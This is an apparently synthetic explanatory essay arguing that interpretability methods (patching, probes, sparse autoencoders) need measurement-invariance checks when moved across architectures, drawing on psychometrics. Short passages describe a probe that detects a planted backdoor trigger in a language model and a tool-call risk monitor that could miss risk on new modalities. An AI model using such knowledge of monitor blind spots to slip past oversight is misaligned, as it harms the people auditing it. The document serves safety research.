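# Testing whether interpretability methods measure the same thing across architectures and modalities

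## What the three methods measure, and why moving them is a problem

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a neural network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Activation patching, probing and sparse autoencoders are among its standard tools. Each measures some part of a network's interior, and researchers use the measurements to infer how the network works.

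*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers developed and evaluated interpretability methods predominantly on transformers that generate text. Researchers now apply the same tools to image, audio, time-series and robot models, and to language models with a recurrent design. The code usually runs, but whether the resulting number still measures the same thing depends on where each kind of network stores its information.

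### Where a network keeps information

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). In other models, a token may be a square patch of an image or a short frame of sound. The model turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and a stack of layers revises that vector in turn. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

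A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. The running total at a position is the residual stream. If one leaves out some rescaling steps,

residual stream after layer ℓ = input vector + all that attention and the MLPs added in layers 1 to ℓ.

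This additive layout suits interpretability work because a researcher can ask what a single component contributed to the total. In text generators, each position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones through attention. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

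Architectures differ most in how earlier text reaches the current token. A transformer stores a pair of vectors (a key and a value) for every earlier token in every layer and consults them all at each step, whereas a recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size, as *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) sets out. Mamba, a so-called state-space model, and RWKV are modern recurrent designs. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the update of such a layer schematically as

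s_t = A_t s_{t−1} + B_t x_t,  y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t,

where x_t is the layer's input at token t, s_t its state, y_t its output, and A to D are matrices. Mamba computes some of these matrices from the input, which lets a layer retain one token and discard another. Mamba has a residual stream as well, so there are two places to look. The residual stream belongs to the current token, while the state compresses everything up to that point.

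Reading the state and reading the residual stream can give different results. Wang and Reid gave Mamba-2 a prompt about the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle stands, and looked for "Seattle", a word absent from the prompt. They used a lens, a formula that converts an internal vector into a ranking of vocabulary words. In the state of layer 28, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it fell out of the top 100 at every layer they read while the model was processing "its northern border", and ranked first again only at the final token. Someone reading only the residual stream would have concluded, halfway through, that the model no longer represented Seattle. The reverse also happened. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never entered the state's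 top 100. These prompts were selected, but the state also did better in a broader comparison. Across six families of tasks with known intermediate concepts, the best state readout beat the residual readout on all six for Mamba-2 and on four or five for the other Mamba models.

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, slide small filters across a picture and merge neighbouring positions from layer to layer, so they hold information in grids of filter responses. A response in an early layer depends on a small region of the image, and one in a late layer depends on a large region. These networks have no attention, no recurrent state, and no last token at which an answer forms. The study of circuits (small groups of components that together carry out a task) began in such networks, though Barez and colleagues report that large-scale work on modern ones remains limited.

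Many current models combine different types of layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 has Mamba-2 layers, attention layers, and mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Wang and Reid read its residual stream and recurrent state but not its stored keys and values, so they call their combined readout of the model incomplete.

### Activation patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the method with a pair of landmarks. It takes three runs of the model:

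1. In the clean run the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the answer is "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the answer changes to "Rome".
3. In the patched run the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation with its saved value from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the output moves back towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried something that matters to the answer. A common score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". To put results on a common footing, Zhang and Nanda normalise:

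normalised effect = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

In a hypothetical example with a clean score of 4, a corrupted score of −3 and a patched score of 0.5, the effect is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5, so the patch has restored half of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores. Repeating the patch at every layer and position gives a map of where patching affects the score.

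At this point, the researcher has measured an effect on the output. Researchers usually go on to say that the component stores the fact, or that the model looks the fact up there. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, interpret the effect more strictly, since a patch traces only the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the landmark tests where the model handles the landmark, and swapping in an Italian version of the sentence would test where it handles the language. Neither patch traces what its two prompts share, such as the fact that the sentence is about a location. A zero effect is also ambiguous, because if an answer requires components A and B together, restoring only A in the corrupted run changes nothing, although destroying A in the clean run would ruin the answer.

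When the clean and corrupted scores are close, the denominator is near zero, and Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can then be far above 1 or below 0. The denominator depends on how well the model does the task and how much the corruption lowers its score, neither of which is a property of the component under study.

### Probing

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains on a model's activations. Suppose someone gathers a few thousand sentences about landmarks, records the activation at the last token of each landmark's name in some middle layer, and labels each one with the landmark's country. A linear probe then computes

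ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the activation, W and b are weights learned from the labelled examples, and g converts the result into a prediction (for classification, usually a probability for each country). The model itself stays untouched. Tested on new sentences, the probe might name the right country nine times out of ten.

That figure is a decoding accuracy. According to Barez and colleagues, it supports only the conclusion that the information is present, though researchers often say that the model knows the country or uses it in answering. Later layers may never use the information, or the probe may be detecting something correlated with the country, such as the spelling of French names. Low accuracy is even less conclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. In a recurrent model, it may also be in the state while the probe reads the residual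 stream.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that information is present in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a simple linear detector, developed by other researchers, for a language model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour. Using residual-stream activations, it separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. A warning system like this can work without an explanation of the mechanism, but its output must keep tracking the same thing wherever people use it.

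### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes a neuron-by-neuron reading of a network hard. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few more intelligible parts. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activation:

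z = σ(W_in h + b_in),  ĥ = W_out z.

Here σ is a simple non-linear function, typically one that sets negative values to zero, and each column of W_out is one direction in the dictionary. (Many versions also add a constant to ĥ.) A feature is such a direction together with its strength on each input. In the basic version, training minimises the average over many activations of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths and so penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Training could lower the penalty without switching any feature off by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to compensate, so designers usually fix the columns at length one. Some versions replace the penalty with a limit of k active features per token, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

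The dictionary has more features than the activation has numbers. Barez and colleagues say four to eight times as many is standard for middle layers, which means about 10,000 to 20,000 features for a model with 2,560 numbers per activation. A few dozen of these might be active on the token "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt, perhaps including one that also responds to other sights in Paris. A person or another language model has to write the description of each feature, based on the inputs where it is strongest, because the SAE doesn't supply one.

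So an SAE directly produces a dictionary of features, the strength of each feature on each input, and a reconstruction error. Researchers often then claim that the features are the concepts the model computes with. A low reconstruction error cannot support that claim, because an SAE may reconstruct the activation accurately without computing it the way the model does. Barez and colleagues list this among the classic pitfalls.

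### The same procedure, a different quantity

Patching needs a vector to overwrite, a probe needs labelled vectors, and an SAE needs many vectors. Every architecture described above supplies these, so a method that transfers badly seldom produces an error message. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six cases in which an interpretability measurement failed but still returned a plausible number. In one, a method for crediting individual attention heads overstated their contribution about threefold on models that apply a rescaling step in an unusual place. All of this evidence comes from a single research programme on four text models, so such failures can occur even before a method is moved to images or robots.

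Moving a method between architectures can change what it measures. In a transformer, patching the residual stream at the word "is" in the Colosseum prompt replaces what one layer holds for that one token, and the stored keys and values for "Colosseum" remain available to later tokens. In Mamba, patching the recurrent state at the same word replaces that layer's summary of the whole text so far, including "Colosseum". Both experiments yield a normalised effect at the token "is", but the two effects measure different things.

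Three questions therefore need separate answers when a method moves.

**Does the procedure run?** This is the easiest question to answer, and much early work on transfer addressed it. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tried several transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV, and adapted a tool for steering a model's behaviour to act on the recurrent state.

**Do two models share a mechanism?** Universality is the idea that similar features and circuits recur across models. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which recognisable patterns and circuits recur, from a strong form, in which internal representations converge on a common shape. They find decent support for the weak form. The case for the strong form rests mostly on similarity measures that recent studies found fragile.

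**Does the score mean the same in both models?** This question is about the measuring method. *F07 — Measurement Invariance*, part of Mechanistic Validity's online standards for interpretability claims, gives an example using faithfulness, a score for how well a proposed circuit accounts for a behaviour. If 0.85 is easier to reach on one task than on another, a score of 0.85 on both doesn't show that the two tasks' circuits are equally good.

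Equal scores in two architectures do not guarantee equal contributions, though people readily treat them as if they do. Suppose the patching effect of the middle layers equals their true contribution in a transformer, but equals 0.2 plus half their true contribution in a recurrent model. If both models score 0.6, the true contributions are 0.6 in the transformer and 0.8 in the recurrent model, so the two models do not rely on their middle layers to the same degree. If the true contribution were 0.6 in both, the scores would be 0.6 and 0.5, and a researcher who compared them would wrongly report a difference between the architectures. Collecting more scores of the same kind would not expose either mistake. Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires, and they call the missing condition measurement invariance, which means that scores relate to true values in the same way in every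 group being compared.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* requires evidence that an instrument measures the same thing in different architectures before anyone claims that a mechanism generalises across them. That order is right, but the check it proposes can only partly establish that the measurements are equivalent. The check trains a classifier on the weights of one small language model, GPT-2 Small, and tests whether it does better than chance on another, such as Pythia-160M. If the classifier fails, the instrument may be measuring something different in the second model, or that model may lack the relevant component. Success shows that the two models have something in common, but a score of 0.6 could still represent different amounts in each.

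The answer matters most to people who audit systems with tools validated on text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses probes on SAE features to monitor language models that call external software tools, and recovers signals of whether a call is necessary and how risky it is before the model makes it. The approach worked on two models, but even there the risk signal needed extra care when the set of tools changed. An auditor who applies such a monitor to a model that also processes camera images or moves a robot arm would still be using an alarm threshold set on text. If the same level of risk produces lower scores on images, the monitor can miss it, and the auditor couldn't tell from the output whether there was no risk or the monitor had failed to detect it.

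## How psychologists test whether a questionnaire means the same in two groups

Psychologists cannot observe trust, anxiety or verbal ability directly, so they ask several questions and treat the answers as signs of one underlying property (the construct). They often compare groups, such as Estonians with Italians, or people who answered on paper with people who answered on a screen. The groups' average answers can differ even when their levels of the construct are the same, because one group may understand a question or use the answer scale differently.

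Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, states the condition of measurement invariance formally, in a definition he credits to Mellenbergh:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w).

Here x is the observed score, w is the person's true value on the construct, v is their group, and F is the probability distribution of the score. If the equation holds, knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their score once their true value is known. Invariance makes scores comparable across groups, but it doesn't require equal average scores, because the groups may differ in their true values.

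Invariance is always defined for a particular way of dividing people into groups. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not across the smaller groups formed by splitting each sex by age.

### The factor model

To test the definition, researchers need a model of how answers depend on the construct. The usual choice is the linear factor model,

x = τ + Λη + ε,

with these parts:

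- x is the list of one person's answers, with one number for each question (psychologists say "item").
- η is that person's true value on the construct.
- Λ holds the loadings, one per item. A loading is a slope: how far the expected answer moves when η rises by one unit.
- τ holds the intercepts, the expected answers of someone whose η is zero.
- ε is whatever else affects the answers. It averages zero and is unrelated to η.

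Each group g may have its own τ and Λ. If α_g is the group's average true value, its average answers are

μ_g = τ_g + Λ_g α_g.

Researchers observe only the left-hand side of the equation. With a single item, they have one equation and three unknowns per group, so they cannot tell, however much data they collect, whether a group has more of the construct or a higher intercept. An interpretability researcher with a single patching effect per model has the same problem. Several items help because the covariances between answers also depend on the loadings. Three items give six variances and covariances. Once the researcher has chosen a unit for η, a one-factor model also has six unknowns (three loadings and three error variances), so it fits perfectly whether or not it is right. With four items, there are ten variances and covariances but only eight unknowns, so the model can fail to fit the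 data.

The construct has no natural unit or zero. Researchers commonly take both from one item, the reference item, by setting its loading to 1 and its intercept to 0 in every group. This assumes that the reference item is invariant. If it isn't, the conclusions about the other items are likely to be wrong.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that for one item group A has intercept 0.2 and slope 0.8, while group B has intercept 0.4 and slope 0.4. The expected scores are:

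| True value | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

At a true value of 0.5 both groups score 0.6, so someone who checked only people at that value would conclude that the item is fair. Among people with the same true value, B scores higher than A below 0.5, and A scores higher above it. If both groups average 0.5, their mean scores are also equal, so comparing means wouldn't reveal the problem.

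### Four levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish levels of measurement invariance by how much of the model is equal across groups. The review *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) lists the comparisons that each level permits.

Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same construct in every group, though their loadings and intercepts may differ. It does not justify comparing amounts of the construct between groups. Groups A and B could satisfy it and still produce the table above.

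Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so a one-unit change in the construct changes the answers by the same amount in every group. Researchers can then compare the construct's relationship with another variable, such as age, across groups, provided they use unstandardised slopes or covariances. Groups A and B don't have equal loadings. If the true value rises by 0.1 per decade of age in both groups, the score rises by 0.08 in A and 0.04 in B, and an analyst who overlooked the difference in loadings would wrongly report that age matters half as much in B.

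Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Suppose B had A's slope of 0.8 but kept its own intercept of 0.4. The slopes would be comparable, but B would score 0.2 higher than A at every true value. The difference between group means reduces to Λ(α_A − α_B) only when the intercepts match too. It then depends only on the true averages and the shared slope, so scalar invariance permits comparisons of means.

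Strict invariance adds equal error variances. Meredith needed it because he was concerned with fairness in admissions and hiring. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and two applicants both have a true value of 50, but normally distributed errors have a standard deviation of 5 in the first applicant's group and 10 in the second's. The first applicant then passes about 2% of the time and the second about 16%. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied researchers leave this level out when comparing group averages, since it has no direct bearing on latent means or slopes. Items with only a few ordered answers are an exception. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance does not justify comparing factor means when items are yes-or-no, and that some comparisons of means with such coarse items need full strict invariance.

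### Testing by adding constraints

In the standard test, the researcher fits a series of nested models, each a restricted version of the one before. The first, called the configural model, is the factor model fitted to all groups at once, with loadings and intercepts free to differ between groups. The second requires the loadings to be equal across groups, and the third requires the intercepts to be equal as well. Each restriction makes the fit somewhat worse, and the researcher has to judge whether it got worse by more than chance would explain.

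The oldest measure of fit is the chi-square statistic, which measures the gap between the observed means and covariances and those the model implies. If researchers constrain more parameters to be equal across groups and those equalities are true, chi-square should rise by about the number of constraints added. In Meredith's data, 86 women and 71 men took twelve cognitive tests, and he fitted a model with equal loadings and error variances in both sexes. Chi-square was 143.27 when intercepts could differ, and 191.05 when they had to be equal, so that any sex difference in average scores had to come from the underlying abilities. Scalar invariance failed because chi-square rose by nearly 48 for only eight extra constraints. One of the tests whose intercepts differed covered general information, and Meredith attributed the difference to schooling, because the men in this sample had more of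 it than the women.

Chi-square has a well-known defect, which is that it grows with the sample. A discrepancy that adds 5 to the statistic with 200 respondents adds about 50 with 2,000, so large surveys reject invariance over differences nobody would care about. Researchers therefore turned to fit indices, above all the comparative fit index (CFI):

CFI = 1 − (χ²_m − df_m) / (χ²_0 − df_0).

The subscript m stands for the model under test and 0 for a baseline model in which the items are unrelated. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of ways a model could fail to match the data. The best possible CFI is 1. Suppose chi-square exceeds df by 2,000 for the baseline, 40 for the configural model, 50 for the metric model and 90 for the scalar model. The CFIs of the last three are then 0.980, 0.975 and 0.955, so CFI drops by 0.005 from the configural to the metric model and by 0.020 from the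 metric to the scalar model.

The researcher would accept the metric model and reject the scalar one, because the usual cut-off is a drop of 0.01 in the fit index. This cut-off comes from a simulation study, *Evaluating Goodness-of-Fit Indexes for Testing Measurement Invariance* (Cheung and Rensvold, 2002). *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007) reports two more simulations and recommends also checking for a rise of 0.015 in RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom, or, for loadings, a rise of 0.03 in SRMR, the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies.

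Both studies set their cut-offs using simulated questionnaires with two groups. The cut-offs have no other basis, and Chen's results show that they shift easily with the simulated conditions. The same lack of invariance changes fit less when the groups are unequal in size, and the change also depends on the share of items affected and on whether the differences all run in one direction. Later proposals for the CFI cut-off range from 0.002 to 0.02. A drop of 0.008 in CFI is therefore weak evidence of invariance in a study with forty countries, or with one large group and one small one.

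### When some items fail

Full invariance is rare in survey data, so researchers most often rely on partial invariance. They let the items that differ between groups have their own loadings or intercepts in each group, and compare the groups using the remaining items. By convention, two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found this too lenient, but side with the large simulation by Pokropek, Davidov and Schmidt (2019), in which partial invariance was sufficient under a range of conditions.

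Researchers know which items are unbiased in a simulation, but they may be unable to tell from real data. Suppose four items have loadings of 1, and group B's averages exceed group A's by 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.3. The groups may be equal on the construct, with the last two items favouring B, or B may be 0.3 higher, with the first two items biased against it. Both explanations let two intercepts differ between the groups and fit equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data.

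The alignment method, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, automates the choice. It starts from the configural model and keeps its fit, then picks the group means and variances that minimise the total remaining difference in loadings and intercepts. The total adds up roughly the square root of each difference, which favours a few large differences over many small ones. If B's excess in the example were instead 0, 0, 0 and 0.3, setting B's true advantage to zero would leave one difference of 0.3 and a total of √0.3 ≈ 0.55. Setting it to the average, 0.075, would leave four differences and a total of about 1.30. Alignment therefore treats the groups as equal and attributes the excess to the fourth item. This is sensible if most items are sound, which the method has to assume. With the 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3 pattern, true advantages of 0 and 0.3 give the same total, so the method can't choose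 between them.

Another method, Bayesian approximate invariance, allows all loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between groups. The researcher specifies in advance how large the differences are likely to be, for instance by assuming that they centre on zero with a variance of 0.01, so that about 95% lie within ±0.2. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, the method works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. When a few items deviate strongly, it pulls their estimates towards the average and distorts the estimates for the other items.

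None of these methods can detect a bias that affects all items in proportion to their loadings. Suppose B's intercepts are τ_A + Λc, where c is some constant. B's average answers are then

μ_B = τ_A + Λc + Λα_B = τ_A + Λ(α_B + c),

exactly what one would see if the intercepts were equal and B's true average were higher by c. A translation that makes every question sound a little friendlier could pass every test above and still inflate the group mean. To catch it, researchers need at least one case whose true value they know or can safely equate across groups, which is called an anchor.

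### Looking at one item at a time

Educational testers usually approach the same problem item by item. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people with the same true value but from different groups tend to answer it differently. For right-or-wrong questions testers often use item response theory, which replaces the straight line of the factor model with a curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(η − b))).

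The difficulty b is the true value at which half the people succeed, and the discrimination a determines how steeply the curve rises there. Difficulty corresponds to the intercept in factor analysis, and discrimination to the loading. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993, *Psychological Bulletin*) applied both approaches to mood ratings from Minnesota and China, and treated them as two ways of answering the same question.

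DIF is uniform if one group has the advantage at every true value, and non-uniform if the size or direction of the advantage changes. The item in the table above is non-uniform, since the advantage passes from B to A at 0.5. A simple test adds group membership to the factor model,

x = τ + Λη + Bz + ε,

where z is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. An entry of B that differs from zero means that the group affects that answer directly, over and above the construct. This version detects only uniform DIF because it has a single set of loadings for everyone. An analyst who applied it to the example, with true values spread evenly around 0.5, would find no direct effect of the group, because B's advantage below 0.5 cancels A's above it. Detecting the crossing takes a further term, the product of η and z.

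### The same questions in person and by video

Most invariance studies compare countries or languages. Comparing interview modes is closer to moving a method from text to images, because the questions stay the same and only the channel changes. During the pandemic, six countries in the European Social Survey let people choose between an interview at home and one by video call. In *Measurement Invariance of Survey Data across Face-to-face and Video Interview Modes*, Zavala-Rojas, Keles and Schwarz (2026) tested whether answers from the two modes were comparable within each country. They examined two constructs, social trust and attitudes to immigration, each measured by three questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions asked, for example, whether most people can be trusted and whether immigration is good for the economy.

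The configural model could not fail with three items, so the researchers assumed it held. For the higher levels, they estimated the differences in loadings and intercepts directly, because the usual fit cut-offs lose power when one group is much smaller than the other. They rotated the reference item so that the results did not depend on a single choice, and used 10,000 resamples of the data to put a confidence interval around each difference. Each level had three comparisons. They concluded invariance if every interval included zero, partial invariance if one excluded it, and non-invariance if two or more did. They tested scalar invariance only where full metric invariance held.

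| Country | Interviews in person / by video | Social trust | Attitudes towards immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1,302 / 240 | metric; scalar only partial | metric fails |
| Finland | 1,337 / 240 | metric and scalar | metric only partial |
| Iceland | 567 / 333 | metric; scalar fails | metric and scalar |
| Italy | 2,183 / 457 | metric and scalar | metric and scalar |
| Netherlands | 1,221 / 248 | metric and scalar | metric fails |
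| Norway | 920 / 491 | metric and scalar | metric; scalar only partial |

In Estonia, people interviewed in person averaged 5.25 on whether immigration is good for the economy, while those interviewed by video averaged 6.41. Some of the gap may be a real difference of opinion, because those who chose video were on average fourteen years younger and more likely to have a university education (61% against 29%). But even the loadings differ between the two modes, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap is real. Where invariance fails, the researchers recommend dropping the video interviews or using a model that allows for measurement error.

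They call the results encouraging, which is fair for social trust. But an interval that includes zero only means the study didn't find a difference, and with 240 video interviews the interval may be wide. The failures look more reliable than the passes. Full metric invariance for immigration failed only in the three countries with the fewest video interviews, where a difference is hardest to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about three of the study's 63 comparisons would give intervals that exclude zero by chance, and the verdicts in the table imply at least nine. This is only a rough check because the comparisons within a country aren't independent, and any single "partial" verdict could be due to chance.

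Zavala-Rojas and colleagues suspect that social pressure explains the difference. People adjust their answers to seem acceptable more on immigration than on trust, and may do so less over video than in person. Iceland doesn't fit this explanation, because there the immigration questions passed at both levels and the trust questions failed the scalar test. The researchers also acknowledge that respondents chose their own interview mode, so the study cannot separate the effect of video from differences between the people who chose each mode. The study does show that a pass for one construct in one country can't be assumed to carry over to another construct or country. In the Netherlands, for example, social trust and immigration gave different results.

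### Is invariance necessary at all?

Invariance fails so often in international surveys that some researchers blame the tests. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, trace much of the failure to the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. For example, the variance of answers to a yes-or-no question is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes, so it falls from 0.25 when p is 50% to less than 0.05 when p is 95%. In a country where nearly everyone agrees with one item, the answers hardly vary, so they can't covary much with answers to other items. The item's loading falls relative to the others and the metric test fails, even though people there may understand the question. This becomes more likely the more two countries truly differ, so a real difference between them shows up in the tests as a flaw in the questionnaire.

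Welzel would rather judge a measure by its external linkages, meaning its relations with the things it should go with in theory. In a reply that Rudnev published on his website (*Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, 2016), Welzel complains that demanding internal coherence leads scholars to throw out constructs with strong and meaningful external linkages.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject both the premise and the arithmetic of Welzel's side. The premise is that value indices are formative, meaning that the items make up the construct, as income, education and occupation might make up social status. Formative items need not correlate, but items in a reflective measure should, because the construct causes the answers. Meuleman and colleagues find that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical reason to call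 values formative and ignores the problems this would create for validating the instrument. They answer the arithmetic with item response models, whose curves flatten near the ends of the scale, so that a group close to the ceiling can share the same a and b with everyone else. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, respond with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration that differences in group means on closed scales generate non-invariance, and direct their criticism at the mainstream factor-analytic test. This narrower criticism has merit, since most researchers run that linear test. It is a reason to use a different model when scores pile up at 0 or 1, but not to skip testing for invariance.

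A more radical objection, from within psychometrics, is that group comparisons never needed invariance. Under scalar invariance, item and group do not interact, so B exceeds A by the same amount on every item after allowing for the loadings. But statisticians often report averages when interactions are present. A drug can have a well-defined average effect even if it helps some patients more than others, and two countries can have a well-defined average difference over a fixed set of questions. Dropping the items that behave differently may even harm validity, because the remaining items measure something narrower than the original questionnaire did. Under partial invariance, researchers can also end up comparing Poland with Germany on one set of items and with Austria on another. The repair methods also rest on assumptions that no data can check, as the 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3 example shows.

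Some evidence suggests that the choice may matter little in practice. Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, used answers about social and political trust from 546,954 respondents to the European Social Survey, in 39 countries and on 11 occasions. Simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from factor scores that allowed for approximate invariance. This is reassuring for country-level comparisons of trust, but it can't rule out a bias that shifts all the items together, since that would affect both kinds of score alike.

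Defenders of testing point to cases where researchers could find out why a question failed. The clearest example in *Advancing Comparative Research* (Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues, 2026) is a question about pride in one's country's social security system. It failed the invariance test, and when researchers asked respondents in an online survey what they had been thinking of, people in different countries meant different things by "social security system". The same editorial cites simulations in which the kind of non-invariance these tests detect biased the comparisons. External linkages would be a poor substitute for the tests, because if every score in one country were too high by the same amount, the measure's correlations with other variables within that country would stay the same.

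The two sides are partly defending different claims. Researchers can compare average scores on a fixed set of questions without any theory of what lies behind the answers. The intercepts and slopes matter when researchers use those scores to claim that one group has more trust, or that one network relies more on its middle layers. How much they matter depends on the size of the score difference. In the invented example, two groups with equal true values between 0 and 1 can never score more than 0.2 apart. If B outscored A by 0.1, the item alone might explain the difference. If B outscored A by 0.3, B's true value would have to be higher, even though the item fails both metric and scalar invariance. To use that argument, a researcher needs a limit on how far the intercepts and slopes can differ, and that limit has to come from something other than the scores being compared.

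## Stating what is measured and matching the parts of different models

Invariance concerns the relation between a score and the true value of some quantity, so a researcher first has to say what that quantity is. Defining a layer's importance as whatever activation patching returns for it leaves this to the method. Mechanistic Validity's *philosophy of science* links this approach to operationalism, the physicist Percy Bridgman's view that a concept is nothing more than the operations that measure it. On that view, patching on text and patching on images define two different quantities, and neither procedure can be wrong about its own, so there is no shared true value against which to test invariance.

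### The construct statement

*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) starts from a question that does not depend on any method: how much does an internal component contribute to a model's output? The model doesn't report this effect, so researchers have to estimate it, and patching is one way to do so. To compare models, a researcher also has to specify the behaviour, the inputs and the unit. For the landmark questions used earlier, the statement could read:

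*For questions about the country in which a landmark stands, the contribution of a stage of processing is the share of the model's preference for the right country over a given wrong one that depends on what this stage adds about the landmark.*

The statement doesn't mention patches, corruption, tokens or attention, so it applies equally to a photograph or a recurrent network. It also excludes something. A layer that only registers that the answer must be a country contributes nothing in this sense, although removing it might ruin the answer. If patching and another method now disagree about a layer, at least one of them is wrong. (The conditions under which a method recovers the contribution are its identification assumptions, which Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers to disclose.)

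### What should go with the score, and what should not

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. In their example, scores on test X, a proposed measure of proneness to anxiety, correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. But ambitious students might sweat too, so the test could be measuring academic ambition. The anxiety interpretation has further support because X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The weak correlations matter as much as the others, because a measure of ambition should correlate with vocational aims.

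Cronbach and Meehl also allowed two procedures with nothing in common to measure the same thing, provided the theory's network of relations ties both to one construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, although they measure the two in entirely different ways. Similarly, an interpretability researcher may overwrite a residual stream in one model and a recurrent state in another, but the score's relations to other quantities have to hold in both models.

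For the landmark construct, researchers could make four predictions about the score. Across the stages of a model, it should rise with the accuracy lost when a stage is damaged, though not perfectly, because damage also destroys whatever else the stage does. It should agree with the results of a method that shares few assumptions with patching. In any model that reads strictly from left to right, it must be exactly zero at positions before the landmark, because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. It should not depend on how many tokens the landmark occupies. A landmark's name takes only a few tokens, while a photograph of the building may take hundreds of patches, and a score that grew with this number would partly measure the size of the overwritten region. Mechanistic Validity requires researchers to fix the metric, the threshold and the dataset for such predictions before they collect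 the evidence.

Applying a construct to a different architecture can remove some of the connections that support it. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Mechanistic Validity lists four connections for it: this attention pattern, a helper head in an earlier layer, the ability to continue repeated sequences, and a sudden change in the loss during training. A pure Mamba model has no attention, so it can have only the last two. Someone who reports an "induction mechanism" in Mamba therefore has at most half of the original connections to support the name.

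Freiesleben (2026) applies the same idea to AI benchmarks in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. His four steps are to define the network, build tests for narrow tasks, check the correlations between abilities, and resolve any conflicts. In his example, reasoning scores should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. If the correlations don't fit this pattern, the data cannot show whether the theory or the test is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, and it likewise seems right to suspect an interpretability method first when it has only just been applied to a new architecture.

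Such checks can turn out badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined which of 56 benchmarks rank 53 models alike. Sharing a score format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, such as refusal (regression weights of 0.275 and 0.138). One popular measure of social bias agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

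Interpretability scores could also agree merely because they all come from patching. Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory* recommends a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between the scores obtained by measuring every construct with every method. Scores from two methods applied to the same circuit should agree more than scores from one method applied to two different circuits. This standard is demanding even in psychology, where it originated. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists use nomological networks to quantify construct validity.

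### Respondents, items and groups

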